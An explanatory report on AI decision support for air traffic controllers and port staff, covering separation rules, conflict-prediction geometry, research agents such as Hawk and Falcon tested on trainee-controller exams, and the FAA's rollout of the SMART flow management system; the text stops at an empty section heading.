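# AI decision support in air traffic control and intelligent ports: safety and human reasoning

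## What do air traffic controllers and port staff decide, and where does AI enter?

AI decision support is software that forecasts, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. In aviation, its main users are air traffic controllers, who give pilots binding instructions and keep aircraft apart. In seaports, its users are vessel traffic service (VTS) operators, who monitor ships in and near a port from a shore station, and terminal planners, who find room for ships and containers. A port that uses connected sensors, forecasting and optimisation software to plan or carry out its operations is often called an intelligent port.

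Air traffic controllers and port staff both allocate limited space, such as a runway, a channel or a length of quay, to aircraft or ships that rarely arrive exactly when planned. The two jobs differ in how much authority people have and how long they can think before acting. Both differences affect what happens when the software is wrong, and they are easiest to see by following one flight and one ship.

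### A flight, from schedule to runway

The earliest decisions concern the number of aircraft rather than individual flights. Flow management means adjusting schedules and routes, hours to months ahead, to keep every airport and piece of airspace within its capacity. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, oversees flow management from a national Command Center in Virginia. The FAA's *Traffic Management Overview* separates strategic management, which covers a region or the whole country 2 to 8 hours ahead, from tactical management, which covers a local area less than 2 hours ahead. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), the agency's AI-supported flow management system, belongs to this early stage.

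If thunderstorms halve the landing rate at a large airport, the FAA's Command Center can start a ground delay program. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* explains that such a program holds aircraft on the ground elsewhere to match demand to capacity at the affected airport. The staff who do this never speak to pilots. "We decide as a group what we're doing," one traffic management officer told The Points Guy, a travel site, which found airline associations represented in the room. Aviation Week's *An Inside Look At The FAA Command Center* describes a slightly less collective process, in which two specialists split the country roughly at the Mississippi, count expected arrivals in blocks of 15 to 60 minutes, and can issue a ground stop or a delay program themselves. In both accounts, a flight given a departure time must wait for it.

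From here on, the decisions concern single aircraft. A tower controller clears the flight to taxi and take off, judging gaps of a minute or two. An approach controller handles both the climb away from the airport and the descent towards it. En route controllers take over for the cruise, each responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. All of them maintain separation, the minimum distance required between aircraft. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the FAA order that governs controllers' work, sets the usual minimum at 5 nautical miles en route and 3 nautical miles near an airport, within 40 miles of the radar antenna (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). Aircraft closer together than that must be separated vertically, normally by 1,000 feet, according to a FLYING Magazine guide for pilots.

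The minima vary with circumstance. A small aircraft behind one of the very largest may need 8 miles because of the turbulent wake. Within 10 miles of the runway, 2.5 miles can be enough if, among other conditions, landing aircraft occupy the runway for an average of 50 seconds or less. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 2.5 miles in one minute, so the margin is about ten seconds. En route, both distances and speeds are greater. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 15 miles a minute and would use up the 5-mile minimum in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore work on predicted losses of separation, called conflicts, and ideally spot them several minutes ahead.

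The controller's decision binds the pilot. In the US, eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* prohibits pilots from deviating from a clearance unless they obtain an amended one, cancel their instrument flight plan in good weather, face an emergency, or are responding to the aircraft's collision avoidance system. Pilots who deviate for either of the last two reasons must report it as soon as possible, and those who are unsure about a clearance must ask. Still, a bad AI recommendation that a controller accepts can become a bad instruction within seconds, and the pilot, who sees much less of the traffic, has few grounds for refusing it.

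Controllers' supervisors make the slower decisions about when to split a busy sector between two teams and when to merge quiet ones. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a perspective paper by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues with contributors from the Portuguese air navigation provider, describes supervisors doing this from information scattered over several platforms, with no integrated tool. Airlines, airports, air forces and the European network manager may have a say, but one supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision. That person has to balance safety against capacity, since each extra aircraft in a sector adds to a controller's workload.

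### A container ship, from the approaches to the yard

A ship nearing a large port reports by radio to the vessel traffic service (VTS), whose operator watches a traffic picture built from radar and ship transponders. According to the UK guidance note *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022), the operator gives timely information, monitors and manages traffic, and responds to developing unsafe situations. The operator may step in after seeing such a situation, when the ship's bridge team or pilot asks, or when a local procedure, such as a countdown to a turn, calls for it. Smaller ports may run only a local port service, which passes on berth and weather information and need not keep a traffic picture.

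The authority of an operator's message depends on its type. IALA's *Revision of Guideline 1089* (2020), a draft from the international body that sets VTS standards, distinguishes information, warning, advice and instruction, and attaches a legal obligation to instructions. IALA's *Provision of a VTS* (2021) expects participating ships only to take the milder types into account. None of these messages relieves the master, the ship's captain, of ultimate responsibility for safe navigation. IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, a short history by the UN's shipping agency, describes early fears among seafarers that shore stations might impinge on the master's responsibility. The agency's 1985 guidelines warned VTS authorities against doing so.

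So both the VTS operator and the ship's master normally have to accept a faulty forecast before a ship turns. The protection this gives is uncertain, because a master in fog, with half the traffic hidden behind a headland, may well defer to the operator. There is more time to act than in air traffic control, since two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each take two and a half minutes to close one nautical mile. But a loaded container ship also needs far longer than an aircraft to change its path, and a dredged channel leaves it little room to do so.

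Near the port, a marine pilot who knows the local waters well boards the ship, directs its steering and speed through the channel, and works with the tugs. The pilot makes these decisions in seconds to minutes. In most ports the master remains in command and can overrule the pilot. Under IMO's first VTS guidelines, adopted in 1985, shore stations were asked not to disturb the relationship between master and pilot.

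At the quay, a commercial company takes over. Days before a ship arrives, a terminal planner chooses its berth and the number of cranes, and probably revises the choice more than once as the expected arrival time changes. A yard planner decides where each container will stand, and dispatchers send vehicles to it from minute to minute. They use a terminal operating system, the software that plans berths, cranes, yard positions and vehicles. Crane and truck drivers must follow its output as they would any work order. A poor plan mostly wastes time and fuel, though heavy machinery moving near people can also injure them.

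### Four things software can do

Software can enter this chain at any point and in more than one way. The usual scheme for classifying the possibilities comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides the functions a machine can take over into gathering information (information acquisition), forecasting or warning (information analysis), recommending (decision and action selection), and acting (action implementation). Each function can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system may be highly automatic in one and barely automatic in another.

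| Function | Air traffic example | Time horizon | Port example | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Display that merges radar and satellite-based position reports | Seconds | VTS traffic picture from radar and ship transponders | Seconds |
| Forecast or warn | Simulation of planned traffic to find overloads | Hours to months | Forecast of a ship's arrival time | Hours to days |
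| Recommend | Proposed turn or change of level to resolve a conflict | Minutes | Proposed berth plan | Days |
| Act | Automatic start of a flight's handoff to the next sector | Seconds to minutes | Automated crane that stacks a container | Seconds to minutes |

Decision support covers the second and third rows, and moving from one to the other changes the supervisor's task more than it may appear. A supervisor who receives a forecast of an overloaded sector still has to think of possible responses and compare them, whereas one who receives a finished plan only has to approve or reject it. That is quicker, but it can also be done with much less thought. Parasuraman and colleagues had this kind of effect in mind when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their primary criterion for how far to automate was the effect on human performance, followed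 by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

The same program can also change class without any change to its code. The sector-planning tool that Mussi and colleagues outline would monitor traffic, predict when sectors need splitting, and implement its plans "either as recommendations or automatically", depending on its configuration. If it acted automatically, the supervisor would watch its decisions instead of making them.

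Writers on ports often sort AI by technology instead. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Embedding AI in Port and Terminal Operations* lists predictive AI, generative AI (which drafts reports and planning documents), agentic AI (which acts on someone's behalf) and embodied AI (which moves physical things). This list helps with reading vendors' brochures but is less useful for judging risk, because generative AI could fall in any of the first three rows of the table, depending on whether it drafts a summary, a forecast or a plan.

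### Rules, optimisation and learned models

The term AI covers at least three different techniques, so you can't tell from the label how a tool reaches its output. *Assessing the potential of artificial intelligence*, an article in Airspace, the magazine of the air navigation providers' trade body, prints a definition that the editors got from ChatGPT. It includes rule-based and expert systems as well as machine learning. Suppliers use the term about as broadly.

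The oldest kind of decision support is the hand-written rule. An engineer might specify that the labels of two aircraft should flash on the controller's screen if their current courses and speeds will bring them within a set distance of each other in the next two minutes. Anyone can read the rule and work out when it will trigger. But it doesn't account for anything its author left out, such as an instruction already given to one of the pilots to level off.

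An optimiser searches for the plan that best meets a goal within set limits. If an airport can land 30 aircraft an hour and has 40 scheduled in the next hour, ten must land later. An optimiser can assign the landing slots to minimise the sum of *cᵢdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the delay to flight *i* in minutes and *cᵢ* is the weight given to each minute. If all the weights are equal and no slot goes empty, the total is the same whichever flights wait. The choice of which flights wait therefore depends on differences between the weights, which a person sets, and a plan that a sales document calls "optimal" is optimal only for those weights.

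A learned model gets its behaviour from data. For example, developers can fit a model to several years of ship arrivals so that it estimates when the next ship will reach the pilot station. The fitting procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how much time a headwind or a congested previous port adds. Such models often forecast better than rules do, but they are hard to inspect, and their accuracy on a rare event depends on whether the past data included anything similar. Airspace notes that learned models shift safety engineers' scrutiny from the code to the datasets and the training.

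Working systems tend to combine the three. A learned model forecasts arrival times, an optimiser uses them to plan berths, and rules reject any plan that puts a deep ship at a shallow quay. If an arrival forecast is off by six hours, the optimiser will still produce a complete plan, and the error may not be visible in it.

### Keeping the decision, and being able to make it

According to an article in Airspace, controllers will always have the final decision, but AI will do most of the work and pass anything unusual to them. These expectations are in tension, because a controller who handles only the exceptions must decide harder cases than average with less everyday practice. Four terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, describe what may go wrong or right.

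Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An en route controller who has it knows, for example, that a climbing aircraft in the corner of the screen will matter in four minutes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it enough against other information. Experimenters have measured it in controllers and other operators, and a separate section covers their results.

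Calibrated trust means relying on a tool where it is reliable and checking it where it is not. This is harder than always trusting or always doubting the tool, because the user has to know where it is unreliable, and with a learned model even the developers may know this only roughly. Skill decay is the loss of an ability that is no longer practised. It is hard to measure in normal service because it does no visible harm until the software fails.

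### Why operators buy the tools

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) traced the pressure to automate to three sources: the need for more safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and the wish to support the controller. It counted possible staffing reductions as part of efficiency. Today the staffing argument for automation is usually that there are too few staff.

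The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that the US had about 11,000 fully certified controllers at work in April 2026, some 12 percent below the target of 12,563, with another 4,000 in training. *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the gap was still about 1,500 in August, although the agency hired a record 2,235 trainees in the fiscal year. Trainees do not close the gap quickly because full certification takes more than two years at some facilities (FAA, 2026). Overtime has covered part of the shortage, rising from 1.7 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025, when it cost $259 million.

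The size of the shortage depends on how the FAA calculates its staffing target, which is disputed. The previous year's target was 14,633, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026). The FAA lowered its "availability factor", which allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic, from 2.14 to 1.87. That change alone would have lowered the target to about 12,800, so it accounts for most of the cut. FLYING Magazine reported that the controllers' union had no part in drawing up the plan and rejects the new model.

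Traffic growth is a weaker motive for adopting AI decision support in the United States than marketing implies. According to the FAA, traffic there is 16 percent below its level in 2000 and the controller headcount only 3 percent below, though over the past ten years instrument flights have risen slightly while the number of certified staff has declined slightly. Controllers now spend about 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. The agency estimates that raising this to five hours would meet its staffing target, and it wants scheduling software to help because local managers still draw up the rosters by hand. This supports better rostering, but it doesn't directly support software that advises on aircraft. The agency's plan makes a separate case for that software, citing lower workload, fewer errors, and machine learning models that smooth out demand well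 before the day of departure.

Other countries are short of controllers too. *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* (John, 2026) describes employers from Australia to Qatar recruiting abroad, which the FAA cannot do because it may hire only US citizens. In Canada, the shortage has persisted but the delays it causes have fallen sharply, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026), so delays depend on more than the number of controllers.

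Ports buy AI tools for more commercial reasons. A quay has a fixed length, a waiting ship costs its operator money every hour, and one very large vessel can put thousands of containers into the yard within a day or two. Safety matters more in the VTS centre than in the terminal, where managers judge a planning tool mainly by how quickly ships are turned around and how often a crane has to move one container to reach another.

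## How does software foresee a collision and work out a way to avoid it?

To warn of a collision, software has to estimate where each aircraft or ship is, predict its path, and check whether any two will come too close to each other. To recommend a way to avoid the collision, it must also find a change of course, level or speed that removes the problem without creating another. Checking the distances takes only school mathematics, and most of the difficulty lies in predicting the paths and choosing the manoeuvre.

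### From position reports to a predicted path

Radar updates the position of aircraft over the UK every six seconds, according to *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in that time. Software compares successive position reports to estimate speed and direction, and smooths them because each report contains a small error.

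The simplest prediction extends an aircraft's current speed and direction in a straight line. This works for a minute or two, but fails as soon as the aircraft turns at a waypoint or levels off. A better predictor also uses the planned route, the controller's latest instruction, the forecast wind and a model of how each aircraft type climbs and descends. The UK's most advanced tools, iFACTS and iTEC, take their climb and descent model from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that supports air traffic management across Europe. The tools compare the predicted paths and let a controller test an instruction before giving it but, according to Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, they do not suggest instructions.

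Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, but most of those aircraft will never come near each other, so software usually discards the harmless pairs first. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes such a filter, which predicts each aircraft's path over the next 12 minutes from the controller's last instruction. An earlier version kept every pair whose altitude ranges overlapped. This was too cautious in a sector where most aircraft are climbing or descending, because two aircraft can safely pass through 30,000 feet five minutes apart. A model of climb and descent based on flight data was therefore added to the filter.

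Even a good predictor lacks some facts. Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine Aerospace America, list several that controllers don't know either: the exact wind at altitude, how fast a pilot will climb, and the cruising speed the aircraft will reach. An aircraft that might climb at anything from 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute could be anywhere in a 4,000-foot band after four minutes, which is four times the vertical separation minimum.

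### The closest-approach calculation

Take two aircraft, A and B, at the same level. Let *r* be B's position relative to A, and *v* be B's velocity minus A's. If both hold their course and speed, they will be closest at time

*t* = −(*r*·*v*) / |*v*|²

and the distance between them will then be

*d* = |*r* + *vt*|

The first formula comes from minimising the squared distance, |*r*|² + 2*t*(*r*·*v*) + *t*²|*v*|². Its rate of change is zero when *r*·*v* + *t*|*v*|² = 0. The dot product *r*·*v* is the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. A negative *t* means the aircraft have already passed each other. If their velocities are identical, the distance never changes, so there is no *t* to calculate.

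Suppose A flies east at 480 knots. B starts 40 nautical miles east and 32 south of A, and flies north at 480 knots. Then *r* = (40, −32) and *v* = (−480, 480), so *r*·*v* = −34,560 and |*v*|² = 460,800. This gives *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|² = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes. At that time B is 4 miles east and 4 miles north of A, so they pass 5.66 miles apart. That is above the 5-mile minimum, so software that made no allowance for forecast error would report no conflict.

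Now suppose that B flies at 460 knots, perhaps because of a headwind that the forecast missed. The closest approach comes slightly later, after 4.6 minutes, and the distance falls to 4.57 miles. The aircraft stay within 5 miles of each other for about 22 seconds, or less than four radar refreshes. In those 4.6 minutes B falls 1.5 miles behind its predicted position, which narrows the gap by about 1.1 miles because the two paths cross at an angle.

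A speed error of only 2.5 percent, which would put B just below about 468 knots, is enough to turn a safe forecast into a breach. The position error also grows with time, and over 12 minutes the same 20-knot error would put B 4 miles out of place. Software therefore needs an uncertainty margin that widens the further ahead it forecasts.

The margin can be a fixed buffer, such as flagging every pair predicted to pass within 8 miles, or it can be a probability. If errors in B's speed follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 knots, B will be slow enough to breach the minimum in about 11 percent of cases. When several quantities are uncertain, it is easier to simulate the encounter many times with different winds, speeds and climb rates, and count the breaches. People still have to decide whether an 11 percent chance deserves a warning, and a lower threshold produces more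 false alarms.

### The same geometry at sea

Navigators and VTS software use the same formulas, under the names time and distance to the closest point of approach. In a ship version of the aircraft example, with the distances divided by ten and the speeds by forty, ship A heads east at 12 knots, and ship B starts 4 miles east and 3.2 miles south of it, heading north at 12 knots. They pass 0.57 miles (about 1,050 metres) apart after 18 minutes. If B makes only 11.5 knots, they pass about 850 metres apart. There is no universal minimum passing distance at sea, so whether 850 metres is acceptable depends on the ships, the water and the visibility.

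Large ships use up some of the extra time because they respond slowly. The International Maritime Organization's manoeuvring standards normally allow a ship up to 15 ship lengths to stop in a full-astern test, which is 6 kilometres for a 400-metre container ship. A turn also takes time to develop after the helmsman moves the rudder, so software that assumes an immediate turn will recommend it too late.

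Shallow water makes avoiding a collision harder. A ship moving through it sinks deeper and needs more room to turn, and the manoeuvre that best avoids another ship may lead onto a sandbank. The software therefore needs a chart, the height of the tide and a model of the individual ship. Menges and Rasheed (2024), in *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels*, review research on digital twins, which are computer models kept up to date with data from the real object. Some of this research uses a ship's motion to adjust its hydrodynamic model in real time.

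The collision regulations also limit the choice. An air traffic controller may move either aircraft, but when two power-driven ships in sight of each other are crossing at sea, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. It should also avoid passing ahead of the other ship if it can. The other ship should at first hold its course and speed. In the example, A has to give way, normally by turning right and passing behind B. A recommendation that B slow down could work geometrically but still be dangerous, because A's master expects B to hold its course and speed. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, neither has priority.

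Finally, the ship positions are less reliable. Much of the traffic picture comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. Many small craft don't carry it, crews can switch it off, and a faulty or falsified signal can show a ship in the wrong place. Radar provides a check, but headlands and heavy rain can hide ships from it.

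AIS data needs a lot of cleaning before software can use it to predict ships' paths. For *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment*, Alam, Rodrigues-Jr and Spadon (2025) took 18 months of broadcasts from the Gulf of St. Lawrence in Canada and discarded invalid identities, duplicate times and speeds below 0.5 knots. They then split the tracks into separate trips and filled in a position for every two minutes. A neural network trained on these tracks predicts the paths of a ship and its neighbours together, and the software calculates the closest approach from those paths instead of from straight lines. This should help most where ships routinely turn. But discarding the slowest speeds also removes ships at anchor, so a port would need another way to account for them.

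### Choosing a manoeuvre

Once the software finds a conflict, it still has to work out how to resolve it. If aircraft A in the worked example immediately turns right by 10 degrees, it passes behind the slower B with 9.2 miles to spare. Turning left by 10 degrees instead would bring the two within about 0.1 miles of each other. Either aircraft could also climb, descend or change speed, and each choice affects the rest of the traffic.

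With headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 flight levels, a controller has 1,440 possible combinations for one aircraft and about two million for two. Researchers have tried four main ways of searching these options. Much of the recent work comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute (a research institute for data science and AI). The project builds software agents that control simulated traffic in BluebirdDT, a digital twin of UK airspace.

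#### Rules

Bluebird's agent Hawk follows rules drawn from training material and interviews with experts. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision tree with two sets of rules. One set keeps aircraft apart, and the other shortens routes and reduces the time spent below cruising level. Controllers can usually recognise what a rule-based agent is doing, but a standard manoeuvre can solve one conflict and cause another a few minutes later.

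*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer agent that addresses this by simulating each manoeuvre before issuing it. Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed satellite-guided lanes. The lanes are 7 miles apart and aircraft stay within 1 mile of their lane, so aircraft in parallel lanes remain at least 5 miles apart.

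Mallard gives every aircraft its most efficient plan and simulates up to an hour of traffic. The simulation covers different winds, slow responses from pilots, and 15 minutes in which nobody can reach any aircraft by radio. Mallard takes the earliest conflict, classifies it by the aircraft's relative height, direction and speed, and tries the solutions for that type in ranked order. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again. If a new conflict appears, it tries to solve that too, up to three levels deep. If it can't, it goes back and tries the next solution. It accepts the first plan that works for every aircraft, which may not be the best one. If no plan works, it falls back on cautious vertical separation.

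Mallard's instructions also depend on events instead of the clock. A plan might have an aircraft turn back to its route once it is more than 5 miles from the other aircraft, so a wrong wind forecast changes when it turns but not whether the turn is safe. So far, the evidence for Mallard comes only from walkthroughs with UK controllers and tests on simplified traffic.

#### Optimisation

Bluebird's agent Falcon searches for the best-scoring plan. It represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, generates many variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and bases the next variations on the better ones. It plans each aircraft together with all the others that affect it, so it can find combinations that no one has written down as a rule.

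Kent and colleagues object that such methods take a lot of computing and often produce paths that look erratic to controllers. It is easy to express a sector boundary mathematically but much harder to express a controller's preference for tidy headings and standard flows. A strange path also causes practical problems, because a controller has to explain it to a pilot by radio in a few words.

#### Reinforcement learning

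In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that earned more, so nobody has to write the rules. But the agent learns whatever behaviour the reward favours, which can differ from what a good controller would do.

Learning agents tend to make constant small corrections, whereas a controller gives a single instruction such as "turn left 30 degrees". To address this difference, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained an agent with only five small actions and penalised it for frequent instructions, which led it to issue them in short bursts. A separate step then merged each burst into one instruction. In tests of steering along a route, the agent did about as well as one with 37 actions, and gave far fewer instructions than the same kind of agent without merging. The tests involved no more than two aircraft,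 so they are little evidence of how the agent would perform in a busy sector.

They also criticise earlier studies for penalising only actual losses of separation, which gives aircraft that pass 5.1 miles apart the same reward as aircraft that pass 10 miles apart. Evaluations can also overlook this difference. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) counts how often aircraft come within 10 kilometres of each other, how often they come within 200 metres, and how often they reach their destination. These measures do not show whether the aircraft would have stayed apart if a pilot had responded late.

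#### Language models

A language model can receive the traffic situation as text and reply with an action. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested this on small delivery drones, using a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model had to choose between accelerating, holding speed and decelerating. It chose correctly in 27 percent of test cases without special training, and in 88 percent after training on examples.

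The improvement carried over only partly to simulated flights. Near mid-air collisions fell from 3.5 to 1.0 per run in the easiest of three scenarios, and from 4.0 to 1.9 in the hardest. The trained model got only between 52 and 77 percent of its drones through without a near-collision. The answers treated as correct came from hand-written rules, so the model was learning to imitate an existing program. Sharifi and colleagues leave a comparison with rule-based methods to future work, so there's no evidence yet that the language model improves on them.

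Larger models have done better at some related tasks. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) tested whether language models could create traffic scenarios in which no aircraft interact. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time at four of five scenario lengths, while several other models left about one interacting pair per scenario. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), two of six models scored about 0.93 out of 1 at telling dangerous situations from normal ones in 94 synthetic test cases. Both results suggest that a language model can follow several aircraft at once, but neither task required the model to resolve a conflict.

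A language model's fluency can hide its errors in air traffic control. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the controller in a 36-turn exchange with the pilot of a light aircraft near San Francisco. The models reliably phrased messages as controllers do, but the content fell short. One model had fallen into a pattern of acknowledging messages and answered only "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and passed the pilot to the next airport's frequency.

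Detailed instructions made this worse. The shortest prompts worked best, and with the longest one the models' errors built up through the conversation. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controller's restored performance. A model that advises a person might therefore do better than one running alone, provided the person corrects its mistakes as they occur.

### Testing Hawk and Falcon as trainee controllers

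Most of these studies use their own scenarios and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues instead tested Hawk and Falcon on the simulator exams that NATS sets its trainees, in a version they call Machine Basic Training. The exams come from a five-month introductory course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. Trainees practise on about 30 exercises in Medway, a fictional sector, and then take exams they haven't seen. The course comes early in training, well before trainees can get a controller's licence.

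The researchers spent a year adapting the course, with 15 workshops for controllers and instructors. Trainees are graded in six areas, and the agents were tested on four of them: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Controlling means giving effective instructions, and coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level. The researchers left out the other two areas, communication and human factors (such as resilience after a mistake). The agents sent their instructions through a software interface, so they didn't have to talk to anyone.

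Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report on each. The instructor graded each area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the three reports together and decided whether each area was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may forgive a small isolated error but not a pattern of them, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

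Such a test depends on whether instructors agree with each other. The researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement in rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59. Both values were clearly higher than for randomly shuffled scores, and the instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. They broadly agreed on which runs were better, but two instructors could still give the same run different grades, so the assessor's review of the written evidence is important.

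The researchers also checked whether BluebirdDT reproduces the college's simulator. When given the instructions trainees had issued, BluebirdDT placed aircraft on average within 0.3 miles of their positions in the college's simulator. Between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft, depending on the exercise, stayed within the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 miles sideways and 500 feet vertically. This shows that the agents took nearly the same exam as the trainees, but not how closely either simulator matches real aircraft.

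The table gives the final grades from Carvell, Thomas and colleagues. An area is marked "pass" if the assessor found it satisfactory and "fail" otherwise.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

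Falcon's one success in January reflects its developers' decision to require every plan to reach the agreed exit level. Hawk missed exit levels three times in two exercises, once by enough to affect two other sectors. Hawk still scored higher than Falcon for controlling on the individual exercises, probably because its rules came from controllers and its instructions looked familiar to the instructors.

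Hawk's developers used the reports to revise its rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position sooner, and give more priority to exit levels. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the assessor noted evidence of forward planning. Hawk had improved from failing all four areas to failing one, although three exercises are a small sample.

Richard Cannon of NATS gave a more favourable explanation of the first failure. According to *Exploring the potential of AI* in CANSO's magazine, the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with a live exam. Cannon concluded that the design was sound and that "the real issue was processing power". That may explain the agent's weak long-term planning, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why both agents failed on safety.

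### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Neither Falcon nor Hawk lost separation in any exercise, but the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, which Hawk later corrected with new headings.

The course teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. In the worked example, the two aircraft pass safely, 5.66 miles apart, if both stay at the same level and fly exactly as predicted, but that distance depends on B's speed. A controller who keeps B 1,000 feet below A until they have crossed ensures separation however fast B flies.

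The same applies to plans with several steps. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb through another's level, intending to turn it away in two minutes. If someone else is talking on the frequency when the turn is due, or the pilot mishears the call, the aircraft keeps climbing towards the other one. A simulation in which every instruction arrives on time would show no problem with this plan.

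This standard matters for software too, even though software doesn't forget the second step and can recalculate every few seconds. A failed radio, a slow pilot or an unexpected wind would affect a computer's plan as much as a person's. The standard also matters when the software only advises, because a controller who accepts the first step of a recommendation has to remember the second, and may not realise that safety depends on it.

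Mallard's simulation of a 15-minute radio failure tests for this problem. Its developers intend to put Mallard through the same exams once it is mature.

### Later results and the state of ARGOS

No further graded round for Hawk or Falcon appears to have been published since August 2025. Newer but less formal evidence comes from *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), which reported in November that controllers who watched the two agents at work often judged them to fall short of good controlling. The study gives no grades, so it can't show whether the agents have improved.

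Some of the controllers' complaints were that Hawk was too cautious. It treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that rate the faster aircraft gains only 3 miles in 15 minutes. In another case, Hawk kept directing an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Hawk's assessors had also faulted it for leaving too little protection, so wider margins everywhere wouldn't fix both problems. Hawk needs to be more careful in some situations and less careful in others, and controllers seem to tell these apart by experience.

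Bluebird also planned a trial with live data for 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, an agent would receive the same information as the controllers on duty and give instructions to copies of their aircraft in the digital twin, with no link back to the real traffic. The researchers would then compare the agent's decisions with the controllers'. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed this trial among the project's aims in January 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

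Carvell, Thomas and colleagues consider EUROCONTROL's ARGOS the system closest to automating controllers' decisions. Like Hawk, it uses hand-written heuristics rather than machine learning. In January 2026 it was still a prototype.

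## What has AI done in air traffic control so far?

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard control only simulated aircraft. The AI used in working control centres does easier jobs, such as forecasting demand or suggesting a new route hours before two aircraft could come into conflict. The largest deployment is SMART, the FAA's flow management system, which has covered the whole United States since 10 November 2026. SMART has only a short public record, and nearly every figure in it comes from the FAA.

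### What the FAA bought

In June 2026 the FAA awarded a contract to Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a software start-up. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. That sum covers more than SMART. The FAA's press release on the award, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), names two products. Flow Management Data and Services will be the new technical backbone of the national Command Center, and SMART is an enhancement within it.

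The purchase is meant to address a fairly mundane problem. According to the FAA, weather, airport capacity and other data sit in separate systems, and staff often have to search numerous screens and spreadsheets for them. Airlines and the agency also plan from different data and on different timetables. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* notes that a clash between plans may therefore not become apparent until flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. Putting everyone's data on one screen would help with this even if the software contained no AI. The FAA doesn't seem to have published anything that separates the benefit of sharing data from the benefit of the software's recommendations.

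SMART went into use on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's extension to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. The original plan, described in Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, was to demonstrate SMART first in high-level en route airspace and expand its use gradually as the FAA validated the process.

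### From 200 data streams to a changed route

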